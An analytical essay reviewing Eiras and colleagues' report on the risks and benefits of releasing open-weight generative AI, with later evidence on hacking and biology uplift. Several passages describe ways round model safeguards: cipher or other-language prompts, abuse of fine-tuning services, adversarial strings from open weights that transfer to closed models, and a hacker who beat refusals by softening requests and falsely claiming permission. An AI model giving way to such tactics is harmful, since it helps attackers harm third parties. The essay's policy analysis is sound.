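# Francisco Eiras on the risks and opportunities of open-source generative AI

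## Who Francisco Eiras is, and what the report means by "open"

Francisco Girbal Eiras is a machine learning researcher who works on the safety of language models. As a doctoral student at Oxford, he led a report on the contested question of whether developers of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, should let anyone download their models. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should, because the benefits of open release outweigh its risks. The 25 authors also argue that governments should regulate how people use these models, not how developers build them.

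A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop them. They can also change its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on servers that its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's service.

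"Open source" comes from software, where it describes programs whose code others may read, change and share. The term fits AI badly because a file of weights can't be read like code, and because the data behind a model matters as much as any program. Eiras and colleagues use it to mean the release of everything, including datasets, unless they state otherwise, but much of their evidence concerns models whose developers released the weights and little else.

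### Eiras's career

Eiras earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering at Técnico Lisboa (2013 to 2016), went on exchange to EPFL in Switzerland and finished a master's in computer science at Oxford in 2018, according to his CV. He then spent two years at Five, a British self-driving start-up that Bosch later bought. He worked there on motion planning, the software that decides a car's path and speed. In October 2020 he returned to Oxford for a doctorate under Philip Torr, Adel Bibi and M. Pawan Kumar of Google DeepMind. The start-up paid part of the cost, according to *Francisco Girbal Eiras*, a University of Oxford profile from those years.

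Much of his doctoral work was on mathematical guarantees about how neural networks behave, so a long policy argument about open models is somewhat unusual among his publications. He also gave a talk to Oxford's AI society in February 2024 on the risks of fine-tuning closed models. He finished the doctorate in October 2024 and joined Dynamo AI the next month. The company sells businesses automated safety tests for AI systems and guardrails that keep those systems within a customer's rules. In that job, the latest on his CV, Eiras evaluates the safety and compliance of language models.

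### Where the report came from

The project began at the Open Innovation AI Research Community's first workshop, which Meta organised. Meta also provided travel grants and logistical help. The authors write that the company had no editorial input.

Meta had a stake in the answer because it makes LLaMA, then the most prominent family of open-weight models, and rules against releasing weights would have hurt it. Eiras and his co-authors suspect a similar motive on the other side, and write that people sometimes exaggerate the risks of openness, "possibly motivated by the economic interests of market leaders". Either suspicion could be right, but neither makes the arguments any better or worse. The authors' grading of Meta counts somewhat in their favour, since they give its LLaMA models the lowest mark for nearly everything except the weights and the code that runs them.

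The report exists in two versions. The shorter one, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), is a position paper with 24 authors that was selected for an oral presentation at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. It grades 40 language models released from 2019 to 2023 and covers only AI of roughly today's kind. The longer version, from May 2024, adds five models from that spring, a section on far more capable AI, and firmer policy advice. Its author list adds Aaron Purewal and Fazel Keshtkar and omits Paul Röttger. Both versions include a disclaimer that not all the authors share every view in the text.

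The tone on regulation also varies. In the abstract of the conference paper's preprint, regulation "is likely to put at risk" open-source generative AI. *Position* (2024), the published version, starts the same sentence with "While regulation is important" and asks only that regulation not endanger the field. The longer report uses the preprint's blunter wording.

### Three stages without dates

The authors divide the development of generative AI into three stages, which they mark off by adoption and capability.

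In the near-term stage, people experiment with existing technology, which is deep learning on large datasets with transformer and diffusion architectures, and investment and adoption grow. In the mid-term stage, use becomes widespread and developers scale up the same technology. Capabilities move along what the authors call a predictable "capability curve", where more resources bring more benefit and more risk but no radical improvement. They expect more agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at this stage, more models that handle images as well as text, and more systems that look up documents before answering. The long-term stage starts with a technological advance that creates dramatically greater capabilities. That might be a new AI paradigm, a departure from current deep learning architectures, or a much more efficient use of data.

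The distinction between mid-term and long-term is weak. If developers reached dramatically greater capabilities just by scaling existing architectures, the world would be in the long-term stage by capability but still in the mid-term by technology. This matters because the authors' conclusion that open release adds only a little risk covers only the near and mid-term. The conference paper does say that a disruptive, unpredicted change would call for a new risk assessment.

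### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in steps, and every step involves code and data that they can publish or keep to themselves.

The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer trains the model to predict text, using trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly scraped from the internet. The model acquires grammar, vocabulary and broad knowledge at this stage. Some of the datasets are public, such as The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that combines 22 smaller ones. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller set of high-quality examples. Meta reported that LLaMA-2 improved notably when the company set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of fewer, better ones.

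The last training step, which the authors call alignment, turns the model into a product such as a chatbot. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. An alternative that takes less computation, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also use this step to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

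Developers then evaluate the model on public benchmarks, such as the multi-subject exam MMLU, and often on private tests as well. To test safety, they may hire red teams, people who try to provoke harmful answers. The last stage, deployment, requires only the weights and the inference code, which is the program that runs them.

Someone who has only a model's weights can use and fine-tune the model, but cannot inspect the texts it was trained on, repeat the developer's safety tests or rebuild it from scratch. The authors therefore grade each component separately.

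### The openness scale

Each component gets a mark from 1 (fully closed) to 5 (fully open), with C for code and D for data, which includes the weights.

| Mark | Code | Data, including weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No public release | No public release |
| 2 | Public, highly restrictive licence (0–1 points) | Access only through a paid online service |
| 3 | Public, moderately restrictive licence (2–3 points) | Public, highly or moderately restrictive licence (0–3 points) |
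| 4 | Public, slightly restrictive licence (4 points) | Public, slightly restrictive licence (4 points) |
| 5 | Public, no restrictions (5 points) | Public, no restrictions (5 points) |

A component's licence, the legal terms of its release, earns one point for each of five permissions: to use the component for research, to use it commercially, to modify it as one likes, to hold copyright in derivative work, and to publish derivative work under a different licence. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both standard in software, earn all five. If a developer publishes part of a component but withholds something essential to reproducing it, the component counts as fully closed.

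LLaMA-3, for example, which Meta released in April 2024, has a licence that earns 3 points out of 5. It earns one point each for allowing research, allowing commercial use, and letting users hold copyright in what they derive from the model. The authors award the point for commercial use even though the licence limits it to products with up to 700 million monthly users. The licence loses the other two points because users may not modify the model however they like or publish what they derive from it under another licence. The weights therefore rate D3 and the inference code C3. Meta released none of the code or data for pre-training, fine-tuning or alignment, so those six components rate C1 or D1. The evaluation code also rates C1.

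A more generous licence on a model's weights does not make its training code or data more open. Mistral-7B, a French model from 2023, was released under Apache 2.0, so its weights rate D5, but its training code and data rate C1 and D1, just like Meta's. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026. Anyone can download its weights, so they rate at least D3, and they rate D5 if they carry the MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-4.5 in 2025. Either way, its training data stays at D1 unless Z.ai publishes it.

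The scale oddly counts everything between fully closed and fully open as "semi-open", including models behind a paid service. The weights of GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which the public cannot download, therefore rate D2 and fall into the same broad class as those of LLaMA-3. For arguments about risk, the step from D2 to D3 is surely the biggest on the scale, since a developer can shut down a service but cannot recall a download. Adding up permissions also hides what kind of restriction a licence imposes. Canadian company Cohere's C4AI licence scores 3, the same as LLaMA-3's, although it forbids commercial use and allows free modification.

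The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a pass-or-fail definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To pass, a developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The developer need not release all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Eiras and colleagues give no credit for description. They rate the pre-training code of both Falcon and GPT-4 as C1, although Falcon's developers explained their training in some detail and OpenAI did not explain GPT-4's. LLaMA-3 fails the Initiative's test because of its licence and its missing code.

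### What the grading found, and the gap today

Across the 45 models, Eiras and colleagues found a rough balance between open and closed for weights and inference code. Training data is mostly closed, especially the data for fine-tuning and alignment, and so are the code and data for safety evaluations. They see this as a problem for their own side, writing that without a significant shift, the advantages of open source will not be fully realized and its risks will not shrink. This limits their argument, because several of the benefits they claim, such as letting outsiders check what went into a model, depend on components that most developers of "open" models do not release. Eiras and colleagues also put the grades on a public website and asked readers to help keep them current.

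Their other finding is that the most open models perform worst. They base this on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two models and their votes produce an Elo rating, as in chess. In May 2024, Pythia, a model with open training data and code, was rated 896, LLaMA-3 was rated 1,210 and GPT-4 was rated 1,259. Ignoring ties, the Elo formula implies that voters would pick GPT-4 over Pythia about 89% of the time and over LLaMA-3 about 57% of the time.

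This does not show that openness makes models worse. Only 17 of the 45 models had a rating. Pythia has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2022, and T5, the paper's other example, dates from 2019, so age and size explain a good part of the result. The lowest rating in the table, 804, belongs to Meta's first LLaMA, whose training code was closed. LLaMA-3, with open weights and secret data, already outranked the closed models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, so publishing the weights evidently did not stop a model from being good. The table lacks a strong recent model with open data.

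More recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they do not answer the question about fully open models. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The difference is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier measured a gap of three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

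A lag measured in months can make the gap look smaller than it is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that in June the open-weight GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had by then scored 60. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, plausibly because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

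The lag is somewhat longer for hacking, the skill that worries governments most immediately, than Epoch AI's overall average. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By these estimates, roughly half a year passes between the first closed model with a given level of hacking skill and the first one that anybody can download.

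## Does open release add much risk with models like today's?

Eiras and colleagues accept that people will use open models to do harm in the near and mid-term. They argue that open release adds little to what those people could do anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. The right way to judge openness is by the risk it adds to what already exists.
2. Closed models are not clearly safer than open ones.
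3. Lack of information is not what stops people from carrying out serious attacks.
4. The benefits of openness are broad.

The premise about information has aged worst, at least for hacking.

### The risk that openness adds

Marginal risk is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. If a library book already explains how to make a poison, an open model that explains it too adds little risk. Marginal risk is surely the right thing to assess before restricting a release, but it is hard to measure.

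Three months before the report, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller, six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates how large the risk is without open models, and lists the defences that already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, judges how easily new defences could counter the increase, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study doesn't establish that the risk is high, but it doesn't show that the risk is low either.

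They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

Eiras and colleagues cover more threats in less depth. Their table lists 11, from financial fraud to nuclear weapons, and grades the existing safeguards and the skills and resources an attacker would need. This roughly matches the first half of the method of Kapoor and colleagues, but leaves out direct evidence of what open models add. The safeguard grades also apply only to attacks "at scale". Eiras and colleagues rate safeguards against deepfakes "Excellent" because of network monitoring, but rate the skill needed to target one individual "Low". Monitoring that catches mass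 campaigns does little for someone whose classmate has made a fake nude of them, and Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest added harm in cases like this.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects that even a careful release-day comparison of an open model with existing tools and closed models doesn't settle how much harm follows, because people can fine-tune the model later. Stronger reasoning also makes misuse more practical once someone has got past the safety training. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

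The baseline also changes with each release. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked whether they would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most evaluations, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. The next developer can point to gpt-oss and make the same argument. Each release can add very little risk while the whole series adds a lot, so it seems necessary to also compare new models with what was available on some fixed date, or with no AI at all.

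### Whether closed models are safer

Eiras and colleagues respond to four claims for closed models, most of which they word as absolutes: closed models have "inherently" stronger safeguards, developers can "always" restrict access, and providers must solve "all" safety problems. Absolute claims are fairly easy to refute, and refuting them leaves open whether closed models are usually safer.

Eiras and his co-authors cite three studies that found fewer safety and security problems in closed models than in open ones. But they argue that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too, for example by writing in a cipher or another language, or by using the developer's own fine-tuning service. They expected the gap to narrow.

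A recent case supports them on how weak the safeguards can be. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker wasn't very skilled, and had edited his own CV on a server he used for attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request, insisted that he had permission to test the systems, and carried on.

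But the gap in refusals has not closed. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Government evaluators also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, didn't stop it from writing exploits, The Decoder reports. Closed providers can also monitor use, screen requests with separate classifiers and cancel accounts. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that open release leaves developers with fewer such safeguards. Closed providers may use these tools badly, as the case of the hacker with 14 victims shows, but the developer of a downloaded model can't use them at all.

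Eiras and colleagues have a weaker reply to the argument that closed developers can revoke access. They correctly point out that hackers can steal closed models, that customers can leak them (as one of Mistral's did), and that some customers run them on their own premises. But these cases show that closed developers sometimes lose control of a model, while a developer who publishes weights always gives it up.

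On regulation, Eiras and his co-authors reply that criminals ignore rules and can build and sell their own closed models, so regulation mainly burdens legitimate users. Their most important reply is to the claim that providers alone are responsible, because it leads into the rest of their argument. They write that much of the danger depends on materials, equipment and practical know-how that a model can't supply, so police, cloud companies and social media platforms can do things that a model's developer can't. Few people would dispute that, but the provider's share of the responsibility may still be large.

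### What stops attackers

Eiras and colleagues divide threats into "informational" ones, which play out mainly online, such as fraud, disinformation and hacking, and "material" ones, which require physical materials, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They argue that the main obstacle to material threats is getting and handling the materials, which governments control, and that the necessary information is mostly available already. For informational threats, they point to the defences that companies and governments have built over decades. Defenders can spot large attacks from traces such as unusual network traffic and clusters of new accounts.

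The argument from materials applies to a person who has instructions but no laboratory, but it doesn't cover a trained biologist who has a laboratory and a failing experiment. Good advice could well be what the biologist lacks.

### Hacking

Eiras and colleagues give two reasons why open models add little to the risk of cyberattacks. First, they argue that AI can't invent new attacks because models do poorly outside their training data. An attack on a flaw unknown to defenders, called a zero-day, can be worth over $100,000, so people had a strong incentive to find such flaws with AI, but the authors saw no evidence that anyone could. Second, they argue that attacks on known flaws would require broad, random scanning for unpatched machines, which existing security would easily detect.

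Eiras and colleagues' point about new flaws no longer holds. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated hacking exercise, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Eiras and colleagues allowed that future progress might change their assessment, and on this point it did so in about two years.

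Open models have only part of this ability. One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, The Decoder reports. Another test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5, according to the US standards agency NIST. The evaluators still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it and given it a way in, TechInformed reports.

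The argument about known flaws has held up better, though it doesn't support the paper's conclusion. In late November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The activity was noisy and easy to detect, as Eiras and colleagues had predicted, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

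The attacks still rose because many organisations don't follow good practice. An agent running continuously can find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected server that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In the report's table, "existing safeguards" means safeguards at their best, but attackers look for the places where safeguards are weakest.

It is unclear how much of the rise is due to openness. The NCSC named open models and illegal resellers together, without saying how much each contributed. If either disappeared, many attackers could switch to the other. A marginal comparison might therefore show that neither adds much, even if the two together have made attacks much easier. This limits the method, at least where attackers have several routes to the same ability.

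Open release also affects how long defenders have to prepare. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking skill has shrunk since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk low partly because they assumed defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them. Defenders do get the best closed models first. The UK government, for example, says it has run weekly sessions in which teams use frontier AI to search its public code for unknown flaws. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Organisations that take a year to install an update also gain little from a six-month head start.

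### Biology

Eiras and colleagues thought AI was even less useful for biological weapons than for hacking, and the best test so far mostly supports them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

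Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI reduced the chance of success) to 2.62. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the people with AI succeeded than of those without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

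AI helps novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than novices using them. So AI does supply expert information, but in mid-2025 novices still couldn't do much with it in the laboratory. This is close to what Eiras and colleagues argued, although they saw access to materials as the main barrier, and the laboratory trial tested practical skill instead because the researchers supplied the materials.

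Both results concern what AI can do in general, not what open models add. But the trial by Hong and colleagues is still relevant, because its closed models ran without safety classifiers, so participants got roughly the help that an equally capable open model would have given. That suggests open release added little for novices in mid-2025, but open models have improved since. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, several months after the trial.

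Developers can also measure the worst case directly. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release to make it as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for "High" risk in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might raise biological capability marginally. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the method is much better than a table of qualitative grades because it tests the model an attacker could make, not just the one the developer publishes.

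The result covers one model from August 2025. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. If closed providers' classifiers work even moderately well, the marginal risk of an open model in biology now comes mostly from its lack of screening, and that risk grows as models get better.

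### Twelve benefits and two drawbacks

Eiras and colleagues list 12 advantages of openness. They say it helps research, including safety research, can cut costs, and lets developers adapt models and control their own products. They expect it to make models more accessible, reduce global inequality, serve diverse communities and let more people take part in AI development. They also say that its transparency builds public trust, that it reduces copyright disputes, and that it saves energy because developers can share trained models. The two drawbacks they list are that people can make open models produce unsafe content and that nobody can withdraw a released model or force users to update it.

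The count of twelve benefits against two drawbacks depends on how the effects are grouped. Adapting models, controlling products and serving diverse communities are listed as separate benefits, though all three come largely from the freedom to modify a model. "Unsafe content" is listed as one drawback, though it covers scams, harassment, fake sexual images and advice on weapons. Someone with other sympathies could count four benefits and nine drawbacks from the same facts. Weighing the two sides would require estimates of how large and how likely each effect is, and whether anyone can undo it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't provide these estimates either.

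Some of the benefits have held up well. Eiras and colleagues wrote cautiously that open models "could" be more affordable and that large organisations gained most, and they expected prices to fall as hosting companies competed. In April 2026, CAISI put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, on most benchmarks. This helps anyone who doesn't need the best model, including attackers, and the NCSC partly blames low cost for the rise in attacks.

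The evidence on diverse communities is more mixed. Eiras and colleagues worried that Western companies trained the largest models mostly on English-language, Western data, and hoped that open models would let other communities build their own. Many of the strongest open models now come from China, which raises the problem of censorship. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so the censorship affects Chinese speakers most. Openness at least lets users try to train the censorship out, though Eiras and colleagues say researchers need to find out how far fine-tuning can correct a model's biases.

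Independent testing is probably the most solid benefit of open release. Clark reports that AISI said in July 2026 it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Government evaluators have since published detailed results. Outsiders can examine an open model without its developer's permission and repeat the test years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of open models comes from such access.

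### Releases that nobody can recall

Eiras and colleagues warn that open models can't be recalled, which they call a significant safety concern, and they urge developers to be careful about what they release. But they also suggest that the problem shrinks by itself. In their view, closed models keep improving and come with better monitoring, so attackers may find old open models less and less useful.

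This seems mistaken. Closed models are better monitored, which gives attackers a reason to avoid them. Attackers also need only a tool that is good enough. Uren argues that routine hacking no longer requires frontier models, and that the hacker with 14 victims could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine. The NCSC's account supports this, since attackers were using cheap open models in autumn 2026 when much stronger closed ones existed. If attackers do abandon an old open model, they will most likely switch to a newer open model, which nobody can recall either.

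A better version of the argument applies to hacking. Defenders can use AI to find and patch the flaws an old model can exploit, so fewer targets gradually remain, at least among organisations that install the patches. Nothing similar happens with fake sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the image models already in circulation, however good the safeguards on later ones became. An old model's advice on biology also stays as useful as it was at release.

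## Advanced AI, the balance of power and the law

Eiras and colleagues' claim that open release adds little risk applies to AI roughly like that of 2024. They make a separate argument, mostly about power, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be far more capable. They define AGI as a system that performs very well on many kinds of cognitive or information tasks. They call discussion of its risks highly speculative and accept that AGI may never arrive. They also think existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, gets too much public attention. Still, they argue that openness makes such a catastrophe less likely.

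Their argument depends on whether developers achieve technical alignment before or after AGI arrives. Technical alignment means that an AI system behaves as its creators and providers intend.

### If AGI arrives before alignment

Eiras and colleagues think nobody could contain an uncontrollable AGI, so it would hardly matter whether its developer had published the weights. They think the aim must be to avoid that situation, and they expect openness to help. More scientists can work on alignment if they have models to study, and an open community may notice failures early enough to delay a dangerous system. They also hope the public could use open AGI to monitor closed AGI. But that would require people to control the monitoring AGI, which this scenario assumes they can't do.

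The claim about containment is also too absolute. Suppose a system follows instructions nearly all the time but occasionally does something dangerous. A company that runs it on its own servers can switch it off, but if thousands of people have downloaded it, some will keep using it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that these users may even have a reason to refuse a safer version. Unlike an ordinary software update, which usually protects the user, a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do.

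Seger and colleagues wrote before Eiras and his co-authors, so their paper isn't a reply, but it challenges most of the same steps. They think open release has done more good than harm so far, and that some future models will be too risky to release, at least at first. The conference paper by Eiras and colleagues overstates Seger and colleagues' position by citing them as an example of calls to keep generative AI closed. The longer report more fairly describes them as favouring "judicious openness".

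The two groups differ on what outside researchers would contribute. Openness speeds up work on both capabilities and alignment, so it helps only if alignment gains more. Eiras and colleagues see reason to expect this, because companies have an incentive to keep making models more capable, while academics have concentrated on the models' safety and limitations. Seger and colleagues argue that leading companies can use whatever outsiders invent in their much larger training runs. They add that outside safety researchers often lack the computers to run the largest models, and that some behaviour appears only in those models.

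Seger and colleagues would rather give vetted researchers special access to closed models, through a research interface or a restricted download. They admit that companies might favour researchers who suit their interests, or steer the research by deciding what access to allow, and they suggest that an independent body could make those decisions. Without such a body, open weights have an advantage, because researchers who have downloaded a model can publish unfavourable findings about it without anyone's permission. This seems to be the strongest argument for openness before AGI, provided that the model is not too dangerous to release.

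### If alignment comes first

If developers solve technical alignment first, the owner of a closed AGI could make it pursue any goal, including one that harms everybody else. Eiras and colleagues point to cigarette, drug and social media companies that have allegedly put profit before their customers' wellbeing. Society has ways of restraining such companies, but the authors find it "inconceivable" that the balance of power would survive if one company or government introduced a closed AGI. They argue that with open AGI, regulators could keep companies in check and consumers could protect their own interests.

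Eiras and his co-authors also suggest that open AGI might help societies resolve conflicts and act together on problems such as climate change. They call the open approach the only path to AGI that could guarantee safety, but they don't explain how it would work.

The fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and other defenders of openness share it. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, said he trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity", as Seger and colleagues report. But people who have the same weights don't necessarily have the same power. In 2023 Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model had cost at least $1.7 million, but that anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Almost any organisation could afford to run one copy at that price. An AGI's owner could run many copies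 at once, though, so a company with 10,000 times as many chips as a consumer group could get roughly 10,000 times as much work from the same model.

Open release can even strengthen the company that made the model. Seger and colleagues note that the company can build other people's improvements into its own products and hire developers who already know its tools. Open weights can still help keep a company in check, since a regulator needs fewer chips to investigate a company than the company needs to run its business. But a government that wanted open models to help balance power would probably have to pay for computing power as well as permit open release.

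The idea that everyone would keep everyone else in check also assumes that people can defend themselves. Seger and colleagues use a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. This depends on what each side would have known anyway and how well it can use the information. It also depends on how many people will work on defences, whether good defences exist, and how easily they spread. Publication usually helps defenders of ordinary software, because programmers can fix most flaws completely and send out the fix automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively expect advanced AI to favour attackers, since developers don't fully understand their models and can often repair them only in part.

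In one example from Eiras and colleagues, researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. So releasing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other models, although in this case it also let researchers find the weakness and warn the developers.

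Defenders can probably keep up better in some fields than in others. AI is already helping them patch software, but a vaccine against a new virus takes time to develop and distribute. If one person used an AGI to start a pandemic, a million well-meaning people with the same AGI might not be able to stop it in time.

Technical alignment only makes a system obey its creators and providers. Eiras and colleagues treat this obedience as a danger when the creator is a single company. When the weights are public, anyone who fine-tunes the model effectively becomes its creator. Eiras and colleagues welcome the chance for different people to align AGI with their own interests, but some of those people will be criminals, and technical alignment offers no protection against them. Open release therefore makes it harder for one owner to dominate everyone else, while also helping small groups cause a disaster.

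The paper's table of long-term risks does not account for this trade-off. It lists 11 risks short of extinction, four common to open and closed AGI and seven made worse by closed AGI, but has no category for risks that open AGI makes worse. Social manipulation, for instance, is among the seven, although a fraudster could also use an open AGI to manipulate people.

### Has the long term begun?

Eiras and his co-authors define AGI as high performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks, and by that definition it has probably arrived. Models have outscored experts on several biology benchmarks and solved AISI's hardest simulated hacking exercise. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

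The technology, however, still looks like the mid-term stage, since the leading systems remain neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. But Eiras and his co-authors also wrote that mid-term capabilities would not have "radically improved". In 2024 they saw no evidence that AI could find a single valuable new software flaw, so their description of mid-term capabilities no longer fits.

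Eiras and colleagues found low marginal risk, but that finding no longer clearly applies. Their long-term argument doesn't make up for this, because it treats alignment as either missing or solved. In late 2026, alignment is partly solved. Developers can usually get models to follow instructions, though not reliably, and they can still shut down a closed model that misbehaves. As long as that is true, it matters a great deal whether the weights are public.

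Competitors and governments can still restrain the companies that own closed AI. Several companies compete at the frontier, and the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode counts against the claim that only open AGI could preserve the balance of power, at least for systems as capable as today's. It also gives some support to the authors' other fear, that a single government could end up controlling the technology.

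### The policy advice

Eiras and colleagues want governments to regulate improper use of generative AI rather than the development of open models. They argue that developers should not be liable when other people misuse a model, unless the model as developed encourages misuse or the developers had good reason to suspect, at the time, that their training data or the model itself was illegal.

They also recommend four practices to developers, wherever these are practical and proportionate:

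- Consult the people a model may affect before building it, and consider whether to build it at all.
- Publish the training and evaluation data, along with the code, intermediate versions of the model and training logs.
- Test safety by the best methods available, and publish the tests.
- Document how the model was made, what it is for and how well it works, and consider a licence that forbids certain uses.

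Eiras and his co-authors insist that all four stay voluntary because they fear that regulation and legal uncertainty would suppress a fragile open-source community. They accept that some harm will happen anyway and want society to support the victims.

The conference version also opposes forcing companies to open their models, arguing that this would put investment at risk because companies need to earn back what they spend. This is sensible for ordinary commercial models, but it is hard to reconcile with the later argument about AGI. If a closed AGI gave its owner unprecedented power, the owner would have a strong reason to keep it closed, and the longer report offers no way to make the owner share it.

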